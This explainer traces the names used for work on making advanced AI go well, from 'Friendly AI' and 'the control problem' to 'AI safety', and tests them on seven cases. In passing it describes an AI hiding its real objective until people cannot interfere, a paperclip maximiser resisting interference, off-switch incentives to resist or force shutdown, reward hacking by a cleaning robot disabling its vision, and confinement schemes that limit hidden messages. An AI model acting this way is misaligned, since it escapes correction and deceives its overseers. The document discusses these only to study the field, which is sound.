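# "AI safety", "AI x-safety", "AGI safety" and "safe and beneficial AGI": the names for the work of making advanced AI go well

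## What needs a name, and seven cases to test the names on

Researchers, companies and governments are trying to make the arrival of highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) go well for humanity, but they have never settled on a name for that work. "AI safety", "AI alignment", "AGI safety", "AI existential safety" and "safe and beneficial AGI" are all in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the all-round ability of a person. Some people treat these names as synonyms, while others use each for a different thing. Several of the names can apply to the same researcher.

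Paul Christiano called himself an "alignment researcher" in *AMA*, an open online question-and-answer session. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced him as "the leading AI safety researcher". A single talk by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to studying the dangers of brain-like AI, involved three labels: it was part of a series on alignment, its stated subject was "safe and beneficial" AGI, and it drew on his blog posts about "AGI safety".

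Someone who knew only the labels would guess that they name different jobs. A safety researcher might test self-driving cars or keep a chatbot from insulting people. An alignment researcher presumably studies what AI systems aim at, and an AGI safety researcher works on a kind of machine that may not exist yet. The show notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022) treat AGI alignment ("AGI doing what we want it to do") as part of AGI safety ("AGI not doing something bad"). Some labels are also used interchangeably, as "AI safety" and "AGI safety" are in an overview of the field by Samuel Bowman, cited in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025).

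The choice of label has consequences. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge each other's results, and whom the public and politicians treat as an expert.

### The basic terms

An AGI is an AI system that can figure things out and get things done across domains about as well as people can, or better. "General" here means the opposite of "specific", not "universal". Byrnes illustrates this in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening chapter of his blog series. Birds evolved a specific capacity to build nests, whereas people reached the moon without an evolved capacity for it, by inventing the science, the engineering and the machines. An AGI would have that open-ended kind of ability, but could still be worse than people at some things.

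People disagree about where to draw the line for AGI. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) compares two well-known definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set a lower bar for what they call "competent AGI": the level of the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In the 2024 revision of his chapter, Byrnes declined to draw a line, saying he had never needed one.

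The question has since become harder to leave open. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The writer Ethan Mollick did give a threshold in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where he tried out a model from Anthropic. It was an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that can be done on a computer, which by his own account leaves out most actual jobs, and his verdict was "almost". Whether AGI has already arrived therefore depends a good deal on the definition, and any name that contains "AGI" has the same ambiguity.

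A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. An AGI need not be a superintelligence. The difference matters because one of the main arguments for worrying about AI assumes a system smarter than people. In Jha and colleagues' summary, such a system would have reason to hide its real objective until people could no longer interfere.

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of comparable gravity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a statement by David Dalrymple and colleagues that very advanced AI "may threaten the survival of the human species, or lead to our permanent disempowerment". A war that kills a hundred million people is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity could recover from it. "Catastrophic" is the looser word, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply it to large-scale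 terrorism and warfare between states as well as to harm from AI systems acting on their own. Byrnes argues that AI could cause human extinction, while a plague or a nuclear war probably would not. Plagues and nuclear winters may spare people on remote islands, but an AGI could take command of military drones and go after the survivors.

Christiano defined alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do", which he calls, more precisely, intent alignment. Other definitions require something else, such as good values or reliable performance of a task.

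### Three things to name

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for three things. The first is the whole project of making the transition to advanced AI go well, which covers AI's benefits, its governance and the avoidance of disaster. The second is the part of that project concerned with preventing catastrophe. The third is the technical problem of building an AI that is really trying to do what its designers or users intend.

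Suppose that a laboratory completely solves the problem of motives, so that its AGI sincerely tries to do whatever its operators want. A catastrophe could still happen if the operators wanted something monstrous, or if a rival laboratory skipped the new method because it cost too much. Byrnes makes a similar point with nuclear power. Enrico Fermi had worked out how to control a chain reaction with control rods before he started to build the first reactor. Decades later, the reactor at Chernobyl got out of control because people did not follow best practices, and no further discovery about control rods would have changed that.

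Even if prevention also succeeds and no AI ever causes a catastrophe, many questions would remain open, such as whether anyone uses AI to cure diseases, who gets the wealth, and how people govern themselves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention research into AI that promotes human flourishing, for instance through new forms of political representation. They place it outside AI safety because it does not aim to reduce harm. The same research is near the centre of the overarching project.

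The problem of motives overlaps only partly with the prevention of catastrophe. An assistant that flatters its users to win their approval has the wrong aim, but it threatens nobody's survival. Some methods of preventing catastrophe also leave motives alone. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists "AI control", which constrains what a system can do, as a separate kind of intervention from alignment. A researcher who works on control assumes that the system's motives may be bad and tries to prevent a catastrophe even if they are.

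### What a good name should do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a concept of AI safety should explain what makes the field's typical research programmes belong together, and that adopting it should help reduce the harm AI systems cause. A name has to meet more requirements than a concept, because people new to the field see it without the definition. Five requirements seem reasonable.

A name should cover the work it stands for and leave out the rest. The three things to name differ in scope, so a name that fits the prevention of catastrophe is too narrow for the overarching project and too wide for the problem of motives.

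A legislator or a first-year student should also be able to get a roughly correct idea of the work from the name alone. Familiar words do not guarantee this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives the example of "AI security", which can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the consequences of AI for national security. Jha and colleagues find a similar problem in European law. The EU AI Act refers to AI's "alignment with human intent", but its treatment of auditing does not distinguish between the different meanings of alignment. Officials who order an alignment audit therefore have no clear basis for choosing between a test for demographic bias and a test of whether a model can copy itself unaided.

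A good name also resists dilution, the widening of a term until it no longer refers specifically to what its first users meant. "AGI" itself has not resisted it well. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a term that once belonged to technical papers and whose meaning has since slipped.

A name should also be neutral on disputed forecasts. People can work together on the dangers of AI while disagreeing about when AGI will come, whether "general intelligence" is a useful category, or how likely an AI takeover is. Jha and colleagues note that Yann LeCun has called the idea of a takeover "ridiculously overblown" and Emily Bender has called it "nonsense", while Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio treat the danger as important. If a name presupposes an answer to one of these questions, anyone who uses it appears to accept that answer.

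Last, the whole project should not go by the name of one of its parts, because people may then mistake success in that part for success in the project. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes a version of this mistake as already common. Engineers distinguish between what a system is for and what it must never do. According to the paper, AI developers have blurred this distinction and treat a system as safe once it does what they meant it to do.

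No name is likely to meet all five demands, because some of them conflict. Everyone understands the word "safe", so it is useful to everyone with an AI product. The words that outsiders grasp most easily are therefore the most likely to lose their precise meaning as others adopt them. Few people want to borrow an odd coinage, so it keeps its meaning, but newcomers can't work out that meaning from the term itself.

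Scope conflicts with neutrality in much the same way. If a name for work to prevent human extinction is to exclude ordinary self-driving car crashes, it has to mention what sets the work apart. The obvious candidates are general intelligence, superintelligence and extinction, and each implies a contested forecast. Plain "AI" avoids the forecasts but includes the car crashes. The overarching project is also hard to name because an accurate name for something so broad would be close to "good AI", which nobody opposes and anybody can claim to be working on.

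People also disagree about which scope is right. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that a discipline should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms. They object to any separate field for existential risk, "regardless of what label it gives this discipline", so no choice of name can settle the disagreement. If they are right, a more precise name for the prevention of catastrophe would make matters worse, because it would strengthen a boundary that should be removed.

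### The seven cases

Definitions of these names tend to sound alike until one applies them to particular events. The cases below differ in scale and in who, if anyone, intended the harm. Harm is an accident if nobody intended it, misuse if a user did, and structural if it arises from competition or institutions without any single system failing.

For the first five cases, the question to ask of each name is whether preventing the event belongs to the named work.

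(a) A self-driving car crashes because of a perception error, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. Jha and colleagues would class this as a harm from incompetence, because the system was bad at its task and a more capable one would have braked.

(b) A bank's model makes unfair lending decisions. It was trained on the bank's past decisions, and it turns down applicants from one group more often than applicants from another who are equally able to repay. Nobody dies, and the harm is spread over thousands of small decisions. The bank may regard the model as a success.

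(c) An AGI seeks power against its designers' wishes and kills most people. For the designers this is an accident, although the AGI kills on purpose. Jha and colleagues use "misdirected competence" for cases where the danger comes from a system that is very good at what it does. Making such a system more capable would increase the danger.

(d) An AGI does exactly what a murderous user intends. As many people may die as in case (c), but here the AGI is trying to do what its user wants.

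(e) Many AIs, each obedient to its company, gradually leave people without influence. One firm hands its decisions to AI systems because they are faster and cheaper, and its competitors have to do the same. Over the years people lose their say in the economy and then in politics. Researchers call this "gradual disempowerment". No system disobeys anyone, and the disaster doesn't happen on any single day. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) defends the more general claim that even successfully aligned systems do not necessarily keep a society safe.

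The remaining two cases are outcomes, and the question is whether the outcome counts as success for the named work.

(f) An AGI sits in a sealed box and does nothing. It has no network connection and no machinery to operate, and nobody reads what it writes. It neither harms nor helps anyone, and its motives could be anything.

(g) Nobody ever builds AGI, perhaps because of a treaty, a technical dead end or a loss of interest. No AGI can kill anybody, and people miss out on any good it would have done. Less capable AI systems still drive cars and assess loans. Anyone who agrees with Huang that AGI has already arrived will have to treat this case as counterfactual.

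## Names used before "AI safety" became common

"AI safety" became the usual name around 2015. In the fifteen years before that, people who worried about very capable AI called their subject "Friendly AI", "machine ethics", "AI safety engineering", the "control problem" or, toward the end, "robust and beneficial AI". Most of these names included a guess about the solution, so people who doubted it had a reason to avoid the name.

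### "Friendly AI"

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

Yudkowsky was writing "Friendly" with a capital letter by 29 September 2000. When someone on a mailing list asked what "friendly" meant for an AI, Yudkowsky (2000) answered in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* with a passage from a work in progress. In that passage, an AI would count as at least a partial success if it did not destroy or modify any sentient being without that being's permission, and tried to fulfil any legitimate request after checking for unintended consequences.

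*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 15 June 2001) defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky had meant to write a small section of a longer paper, but the draft he circulated in April was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper, as he reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001).

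He had in mind systems that might improve themselves far past the human level. He therefore ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a method would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain such an AI by force. The remaining option was to build an AI with benevolent goals from the start.

Yudkowsky answered the possible objection that no definition of benevolence is safe, because an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, might turn the whole solar system into computing hardware and kill everyone. He replied that this story is only persuasive because everyone who hears it can tell that the AI is behaving in an unfriendly way. People have complex mental machinery for such judgements, and an AI that fully understood it might not need a compromise definition. *From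 Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts that he later proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would carry out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed.

Friendly AI covers more than intent alignment does. The AGI that carries out a murderer's plan in case (d) does what its user intends, but it violates the 2000 definition in two ways. The sealed AGI in case (f) isn't a success either, because it benefits nobody. Yudkowsky later wrote in an encyclopedia entry, *Friendly AI*, that some things, such as a rock, are neither Friendly nor unFriendly. The lending model in case (b) falls outside the definition because it makes no plans.

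By 2012, even the most frequent users of the term "Friendly AI" disagreed about its meaning. On LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, a post by ChrisHallquist (2012), *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, urged people to say what they meant instead of using the phrase. One reader responded with a collection of definitions. Yudkowsky had generally used the term for any advanced AI that turns out well for people. In 2002, Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had treated it as the name of Yudkowsky's particular approach and offered an alternative. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, wrote in the thread that he and his co-authors reserved it for AI with a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that the system tries to maximise.

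One commenter in the thread wrote, more bluntly, that the term was meant to get people to agree that Friendly AI was a good thing before they knew what it meant. Another replied that this is normal for a program nobody has written yet, since people can want a fast way to sort a list before they know how to write one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, while the dispute over Friendly AI was partly about what the finished program should do.

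The sound of the name was a bigger problem with outsiders. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) explained "Friendly" as "nice rather than hostile". Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, complained in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* that the term might suggest MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the fussy robot from *Star Wars*, and that it sounded "a bit whimsical for a serious research program". A commenter who talked to parts of the British government about AGI said he could never use the term there without undermining his own points. Another had found that people took it to mean an AI that is your friend, or one that obeys orders. Yudkowsky had tried to prevent this. He wrote in 2001 that the name did not imply copying human friendship instincts, and he capitalized "Friendly" to set it apart from the everyday word, though the difference is lost in speech.

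The word "friendly" still has defenders, and one of their arguments compares people facing advanced AI to ants facing humans. An ant has little reason to care how well humans are "aligned" with its goals, and no human is "safe" for an ant, because humans are too much more powerful. The ant's concern is whether humans are friendly to ants. On this view, friendliness is a disposition and an active choice, while "safe" and "aligned" describe passive states.

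The ant argument has some force against "safe", because the sealed AGI is safe only as long as the box holds, whatever its motives. The argument is much weaker against "aligned", at least in Christiano's sense, because an AI that is *trying* to do what its operators want also has a disposition, though a different one. A kind disposition is also not enough to protect the ant, since someone who is fond of ants may still step on them. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem because it concerns the AI's behaviour and leaves open what produces it. The ant argument therefore defends the everyday sense of "friendly", the one that makes people think of C-3PO.

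A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, whom Muehlhauser's reply suggests was Yudkowsky, offered a different defence of "Friendly AI", saying it was "there to just not sound like anything". Such a name at least doesn't mislead anyone, and the commenter thought a replacement might come from Greek or Latin roots. Muehlhauser answered that MIRI most needed brilliant researchers, and that a "whimsical home-brewed term" made them hard to attract. He had a point, since a name that needs a long explanation does little to draw newcomers. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) still used the term, and LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* dates its replacement by "AI alignment" to around 2015.

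### "Machine ethics" and "AI safety engineering"

"Machine ethics" is older and came from outside Yudkowsky's circle. The *Timeline of AI safety* traces it to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop in *AI Magazine*. Waldrop reasoned that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it, so people should think explicitly about those values. A 2005 symposium defined the scope of the field, and in 2008 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on how to build artificial moral agents.

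"Machine ethics" was a name for work on giving machines the moral judgement they lack. Even fairly stupid machines can need such judgement, such as an armed robot that has to tell soldiers from civilians. Some writers also used the name for work on much more capable machines. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wanted a machine ethics for an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines and far surpass human intelligence.

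Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought machine ethics was the wrong approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he complained that most papers on the subject were purely philosophical debates about which principles to install, such as Kantian or utilitarian ones. He argued that no choice would satisfy everyone, because people's ethical norms differ, and that even a machine with human-level morals would be unacceptable, because humans sometimes act immorally. In an interview with MIRI, he added that he was particularly worried about an "artificial ethicist" making live-or-die decisions. He thought people needed machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding", and he proposed a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", to build them.

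Part of the new field was confinement. Yampolskiy wanted to keep a superintelligence in an environment from which it could not exchange information without authorisation, and to ask it only "safe questions", which are questions a human could answer without help. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test, and no idea which is more likely to work. She could ask the AI which to try first. The answer fits into a single bit, which leaves very little room for a hidden message, and a bad answer would only delay the cure by about three years. The drawback is that the AI could save people time but couldn't tell them anything they could not have discovered themselves.

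Yampolskiy's harder "grand challenge" for the field was to develop safety mechanisms that would keep working in a machine that can design its own successor, through what might be thousands of generations without human involvement. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. He acknowledged that some people thought this was impossible, and that a single bug would void every guarantee.

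He also wanted review boards to screen AI research, and restrictions or bans on work that might lead to uncontrolled AGI. These proposals are more regulation than engineering. He wrote that using AI to sort mail or check spelling was fine and posed no existential risk. Under this approach, a sealed AGI that does nothing, case (f), and a world that never builds AGI, case (g), are both close to successes. Yudkowsky would consider both failures, or at best postponements.

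The weak point in Yampolskiy's case against ethics is the phrase "law abiding". He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people and robots do not need to share values as long as they share a law that keeps the peace between them. That is plausible while robots still need people as trading partners. But once robots are vastly more capable, if nobody can force them to obey the law, they will keep obeying it only if their own motives lead them to, so their values matter after all.

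Yampolskiy wanted scientific work to supplement the philosophy of machine ethics rather than replace it, and thought that safety engineers should know the ethics literature. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) was more critical of the word "ethics". He wrote that nuclear scientists had moved on to working out how to contain fusion, which nobody calls "nuclear ethics".

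Muehlhauser worried that the related label "ethical AGI" sounded too philosophical, that it seemed to assume objective moral truths, which many people reject, and that it implied most of the work lay in choosing the AI's goal, which he did not believe. Yudkowsky had once assumed objective morality by default, and in *Re: AI safeguards* (2000) he admitted that this was the main reason he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI. A name that mentions ethics makes it easier to make the same mistake of thinking that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find moral truths, and that finding them would be enough to make it act on them, so no safeguards would be needed.

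"Machine ethics" remained the name of an academic field but did not become the general name for work on very capable AI. "AI safety engineering" was shortened to "AI safety", and Yampolskiy's own paper already used the phrase "AI safety research".

### The "control problem"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "control problem" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The mathematician I. J. Good had raised the same worry in the 1960s, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

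Burden et al. retell Bostrom's best-known example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who tried to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Setting a limit does not obviously help, because an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for recounting them.

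Burden and colleagues explain why it is hard to design an off switch for an AI that maximises a utility function. An AI that places too little value on being switched off will resist, and one that places too much value on it will try to make people press the switch. If the designers tune the value so that the AI is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent.

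Bostrom's control problem included shaping what a superintelligence wants as well as limiting what it can do, but the word "control" mostly suggests the limits. Muehlhauser saw this as an advantage, because containment sounds feasible to most people and they could learn later that it probably wasn't the ultimate solution. This is an odd reason to favor a name, since it depends on giving newcomers the wrong idea. He also expected some people to associate the word with slavery and ask what gave anyone the right to confine a conscious machine. One of his commenters made the more basic objection that "control" implies constraining something hostile, whereas the aim of Friendly AI was to build something that wasn't hostile.

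The name "AI control" also doesn't specify who is in control. In case (d), the murderer controls the AGI perfectly, and in case (e), people lose their influence even though every company controls its own AI systems. The term has since narrowed to mean work that constrains AI systems without changing their motives.

### "Robust and beneficial AI"

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". "Robust" roughly meant that a system keeps working as intended, including under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, and "beneficial" meant that society gains from it. The accompanying research agenda included legal liability for self-driving cars, the effects of AI on jobs, and the possibility of superintelligence.

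This name therefore covers both the car crash of case (a) and the unfair loans of case (b). "Beneficial" also means more than harmless, since a sealed AGI could be harmless but would benefit nobody. The name's breadth suited a letter that sought signatures from across AI research, because people could sign it without believing that superintelligence was near.

"Robust and beneficial AI" was an awkward name for a field, which is probably why it did not last. It describes a kind of AI, and researchers could not easily use it to describe themselves. Muehlhauser preferred "beneficial AGI" to "ethical AGI", but thought it still sounded more like a group of cranks writing about how AGI should be "nice" than like a mathematical discipline. Adding "robust" partly fixes that. OpenAI continued to use "beneficial" in the phrase "safe and beneficial AGI", while Stuart Russell was promoting "value alignment".

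### A scope that went without saying

Apart from "machine ethics" and "robust and beneficial AI", these names were used by a small group of people thinking about very capable future systems. In October 2000 the writer Damien Broderick, in an exchange preserved in Yudkowsky's *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (2000), predicted that mainstream AI researchers would find the whole idea premature, as if the designers of a horse and buggy were making sure that its windshield could survive the sound barrier. Broderick did not share that view, but it helps explain why the group stayed small.

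The small group who used these early names didn't have to specify which kind of AI they meant. Neither "Friendly AI" nor "the control problem" mentions superintelligence. Yampolskiy could write "AI safety" and expect his readers to think of a machine that redesigns itself rather than a car's brakes. When a much larger group of researchers adopted "AI safety", they could not tell from the words that the term had once had such a specific meaning.

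## "AI safety": three definitions and the dispute over its breadth

People who feared that AI might cause human extinction helped widen the term "AI safety" themselves, according to David Krueger, an AI researcher who has long been one of them. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that they adopted the term around 2015, in what he sees as a partly successful attempt to gain legitimacy. Work on extinction then came under the same name as work on ordinary failures, such as self-driving cars that crash. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016).

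### What "safety" meant in 2016

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, by which they mean cases where a designer builds a system for an intended task but the system does something harmful and unexpected. They say that in public discussions, people often call reducing the risk of such accidents "AI safety".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example and sorts the robot's possible accidents by cause. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If it earns reward only for cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase, and if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. Or the designer may have the right objective but no practical way to check it often. The robot should throw away a candy wrapper and keep a phone, but it can't ask someone about every object. Even with the right objective, the learning can go wrong. The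 robot may try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or use methods it learned in the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

This definition covers accidents of any size, from a broken vase to case (c), in which an AGI kills most people against its designers' wishes. Researchers who found talk of superintelligence embarrassing could work on the small accidents, and Amodei and colleagues gave them a reason to. They wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They described MIRI and similar groups as a neighbouring "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning.

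All this fits Krueger's account of what the term came to include, but it is weaker support for his account of why. He was close to the events, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks him for detailed feedback and Christiano, a co-author, had support from a Future of Life Institute grant programme. But the paper gives a technical reason for its approach, which is that practical work on current systems will probably help against many different risks, both short-term and long-term. Someone could believe that without thinking about legitimacy. The paper also treats the name "AI safety" as already current, and Yampolskiy had written of "AI safety research" three years earlier. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" added a list of problems on which a machine learning researcher could run experiments.

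Their "AI safety" was also narrower in one respect than the term later became. The AGI that carries out a murderer's plan in case (d) does not cause an accident, because its user wants the deaths. The unfair loans in case (b) arguably are an accident, since the bank did not intend the unfairness. Yet Amodei and colleagues listed fairness under "Related Problems in Safety", alongside privacy, security, abuse and economic policy. That heading leaves it unclear whether these problems are part of safety or only related to it.

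Later writers read the same paper in opposite ways. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it the landmark paper of AI safety, and describes the field as being about the long-term risks of creating AGI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real-world cases and looks for difficulties the original framework missed. The paper's definition covered accidents as small as a broken vase and as large as the end of the world, but people evidently still took it to be about only one or the other.

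### "Short-term" and "long-term" safety

For a while, people tried to separate the two by calling the prevention of extinction "long-term safety" and nearly everything else "short-term safety". Krueger objects that "short-term safety" covered both researchers who study fairness and accountability and engineers who keep cars from crashing, although the two groups had almost nothing to do with each other. Krueger also objects that "long-term" implied that any existential danger was far away.

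The second complaint became more serious as forecasts shortened. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalled that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades ahead. By the time he wrote, many estimates had fallen below ten years. Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on AI safety, concluded that people should stop using "near-term" and "long-term" for this distinction, because it was confusing to call something "long-term" when many leading experts thought it might happen within the decade.

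The labels would have been poor even if the forecasts had not changed, because they refer to timing when people mean severity. A car crash in 2060 would be an ordinary accident in the distant future, while a pandemic that someone designs with AI next year would be a catastrophe in the near future. Anyone who described their work as "long-term safety" also had to accept a forecast.

### Three conceptions

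Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would give a very wide definition of "AI safety" if asked, but follow a narrower one in practice.

They call the wide definition the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. The harm can be of any size or kind and occur at any time, and the research can use any method. Work on biased hiring software and work on extinction both count. Because the definition includes development, it also covers harm that occurs before anyone uses a system, such as environmental damage from training it.

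Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite four definitions as evidence that researchers accept the Safety Conception, but only one really matches it. Amodei and colleagues define accidents as unintended, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, also limits AI safety to "unintended behavior". The US AI Safety Institute spoke of the risks of *advanced* AI. Only Wikipedia's definition includes accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and Wikipedia adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. The Safety Conception is therefore more of a proposal and less of a common starting point than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest.

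Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about extreme harm from future AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They find it in MIRI's explanations of its work and in a definition of "ML safety" (machine learning safety) by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. These researchers emphasize "long-term and long-tail risks", which roughly means catastrophic risks.

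The Engineering Conception defines AI safety by the methods of safety engineers, who identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and suggest how to reduce the total risk. Many people recommend applying these methods to AI, but under the Engineering Conception, work is AI safety only to the extent that it uses them. This would exclude the philosophical argument that intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

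### The argument for the widest definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which of these concepts people *should* use. They want such a concept to explain the field's unity and to reduce harm, and they judge each one by how well it does both.

Their argument from the first purpose has four steps:

1. The typical projects look very different from each other. Some are philosophy, for example, and others are statistical methods for spotting unusual inputs.
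2. The aim of preventing harm explains why they belong together.
3. Any narrower concept leaves out some typical projects or hides important connections between them.
4. Any wider concept lets in projects that do not aim to prevent harm, and then nothing seems to unite the collection.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. To support it, they point out that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. A method for finding out what happens inside a neural network has no special connection to catastrophe, so a field limited to catastrophic risks would have to exclude it or make an exception for it. They add that small and large harms can have the same cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in the text it learned from. In their view, some catastrophic risks, such as ordinary people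 permanently losing political power, are larger versions of problems that researchers on social harm already study.

These problems are connected, but a shared cause does not make them the same. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 hateful messages may be good enough to sell, but the same rate is not good enough for requests for a deadly pathogen. Greater capability would also help in case (a) and make case (c) worse. The third step gives a good reason to keep the word "safety" broad, but it does not rule out a narrower field within it, just as the breadth of medicine does not make cardiology arbitrary.

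For the second purpose, they compare three imaginary research communities. In the first, people choose projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and politicians consult experts purely for their knowledge of how to prevent harm. The second community does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, while the third considers only work that is recognisably engineering. These restrictions give some useful projects lower priority and keep some useful experts out of political discussions, so the first community prevents more harm than the other two.

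They also worry that defining the field by catastrophic risk might favour insiders, and that companies could talk about remote catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Insiders might be favoured because, if two teams run similar and equally good experiments on a current model, but only one adds that the results will carry over to future, more dangerous systems, only that team's paper counts as AI safety. People who already hold the catastrophic view are the most likely to add that claim.

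The comparison of the three communities is less informative than it looks, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first one sets its priorities by merit. Any community that did so would do better than one with an extra restriction, whatever it called its field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini still need a reason to believe that a wider concept would produce such a community. It might not, since they say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and assess than work on future ones. In a field that covered every harm, the easier work might attract most of the grants and publications, even if the harder work would prevent more harm.

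They also count only what happens inside AI safety. Cancer researchers do not study heart disease, but this does not harm heart patients, because cardiologists do. Similarly, restricting AI safety to catastrophe would do little damage to research on bias if another field did that research with enough money and influence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have the stronger argument about influence. If governments turn to "AI safety" experts when they write rules for AI, people whose work falls outside the term have less say in the rules.

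They consider the objection that the Safety Conception is so wide that it means nothing. They reply that much work on the ethics and politics of AI has some aim other than preventing harm. Some of it concerns who may legitimately exercise power through AI, or what justice requires for people an AI system has already harmed. Other work is meant to make automated decisions explainable because people are entitled to an explanation, whether or not it prevents harm. Under the Safety Conception, this work counts as AI safety only if it also serves to reduce harm.

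Another objection is that a wider field would pay less attention to catastrophes and would therefore be less safe. They answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it does not. Readers who think extinction is a serious possibility will probably disagree with that suspicion, but about how big the danger is rather than what "safety" means.

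### Yudkowsky and Aguirre against Nelson

The case for separate names was discussed publicly in March 2024, after a committee that advises the White House held a panel discussion on what "AI safety" should include. Albergotti (2024) asked several people involved for their views in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*.

Yudkowsky wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. He said these are different risks, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems in different ways. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, recommended more precise language in general, so that people worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. He guessed that "safety" had covered about as much as it could before people started to add other adjectives.

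Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, agreed with them and pointed to the American agency for workplace safety. It protects workers from physical harm, and nobody asks it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions, because no single agency could do all that. Google's image generator had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and many people ridiculed the company for it. He worried that if the public came to associate "AI safety" with such arguments over diversity, work to keep terrorists from building bioweapons might lose support it would otherwise have from all parties.

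When several problems share one name, people can also mistake success at one for success at another. A company that has made its chatbot more polite can truthfully announce progress in "safety" even if it does not know how to keep a superintelligence from killing people.

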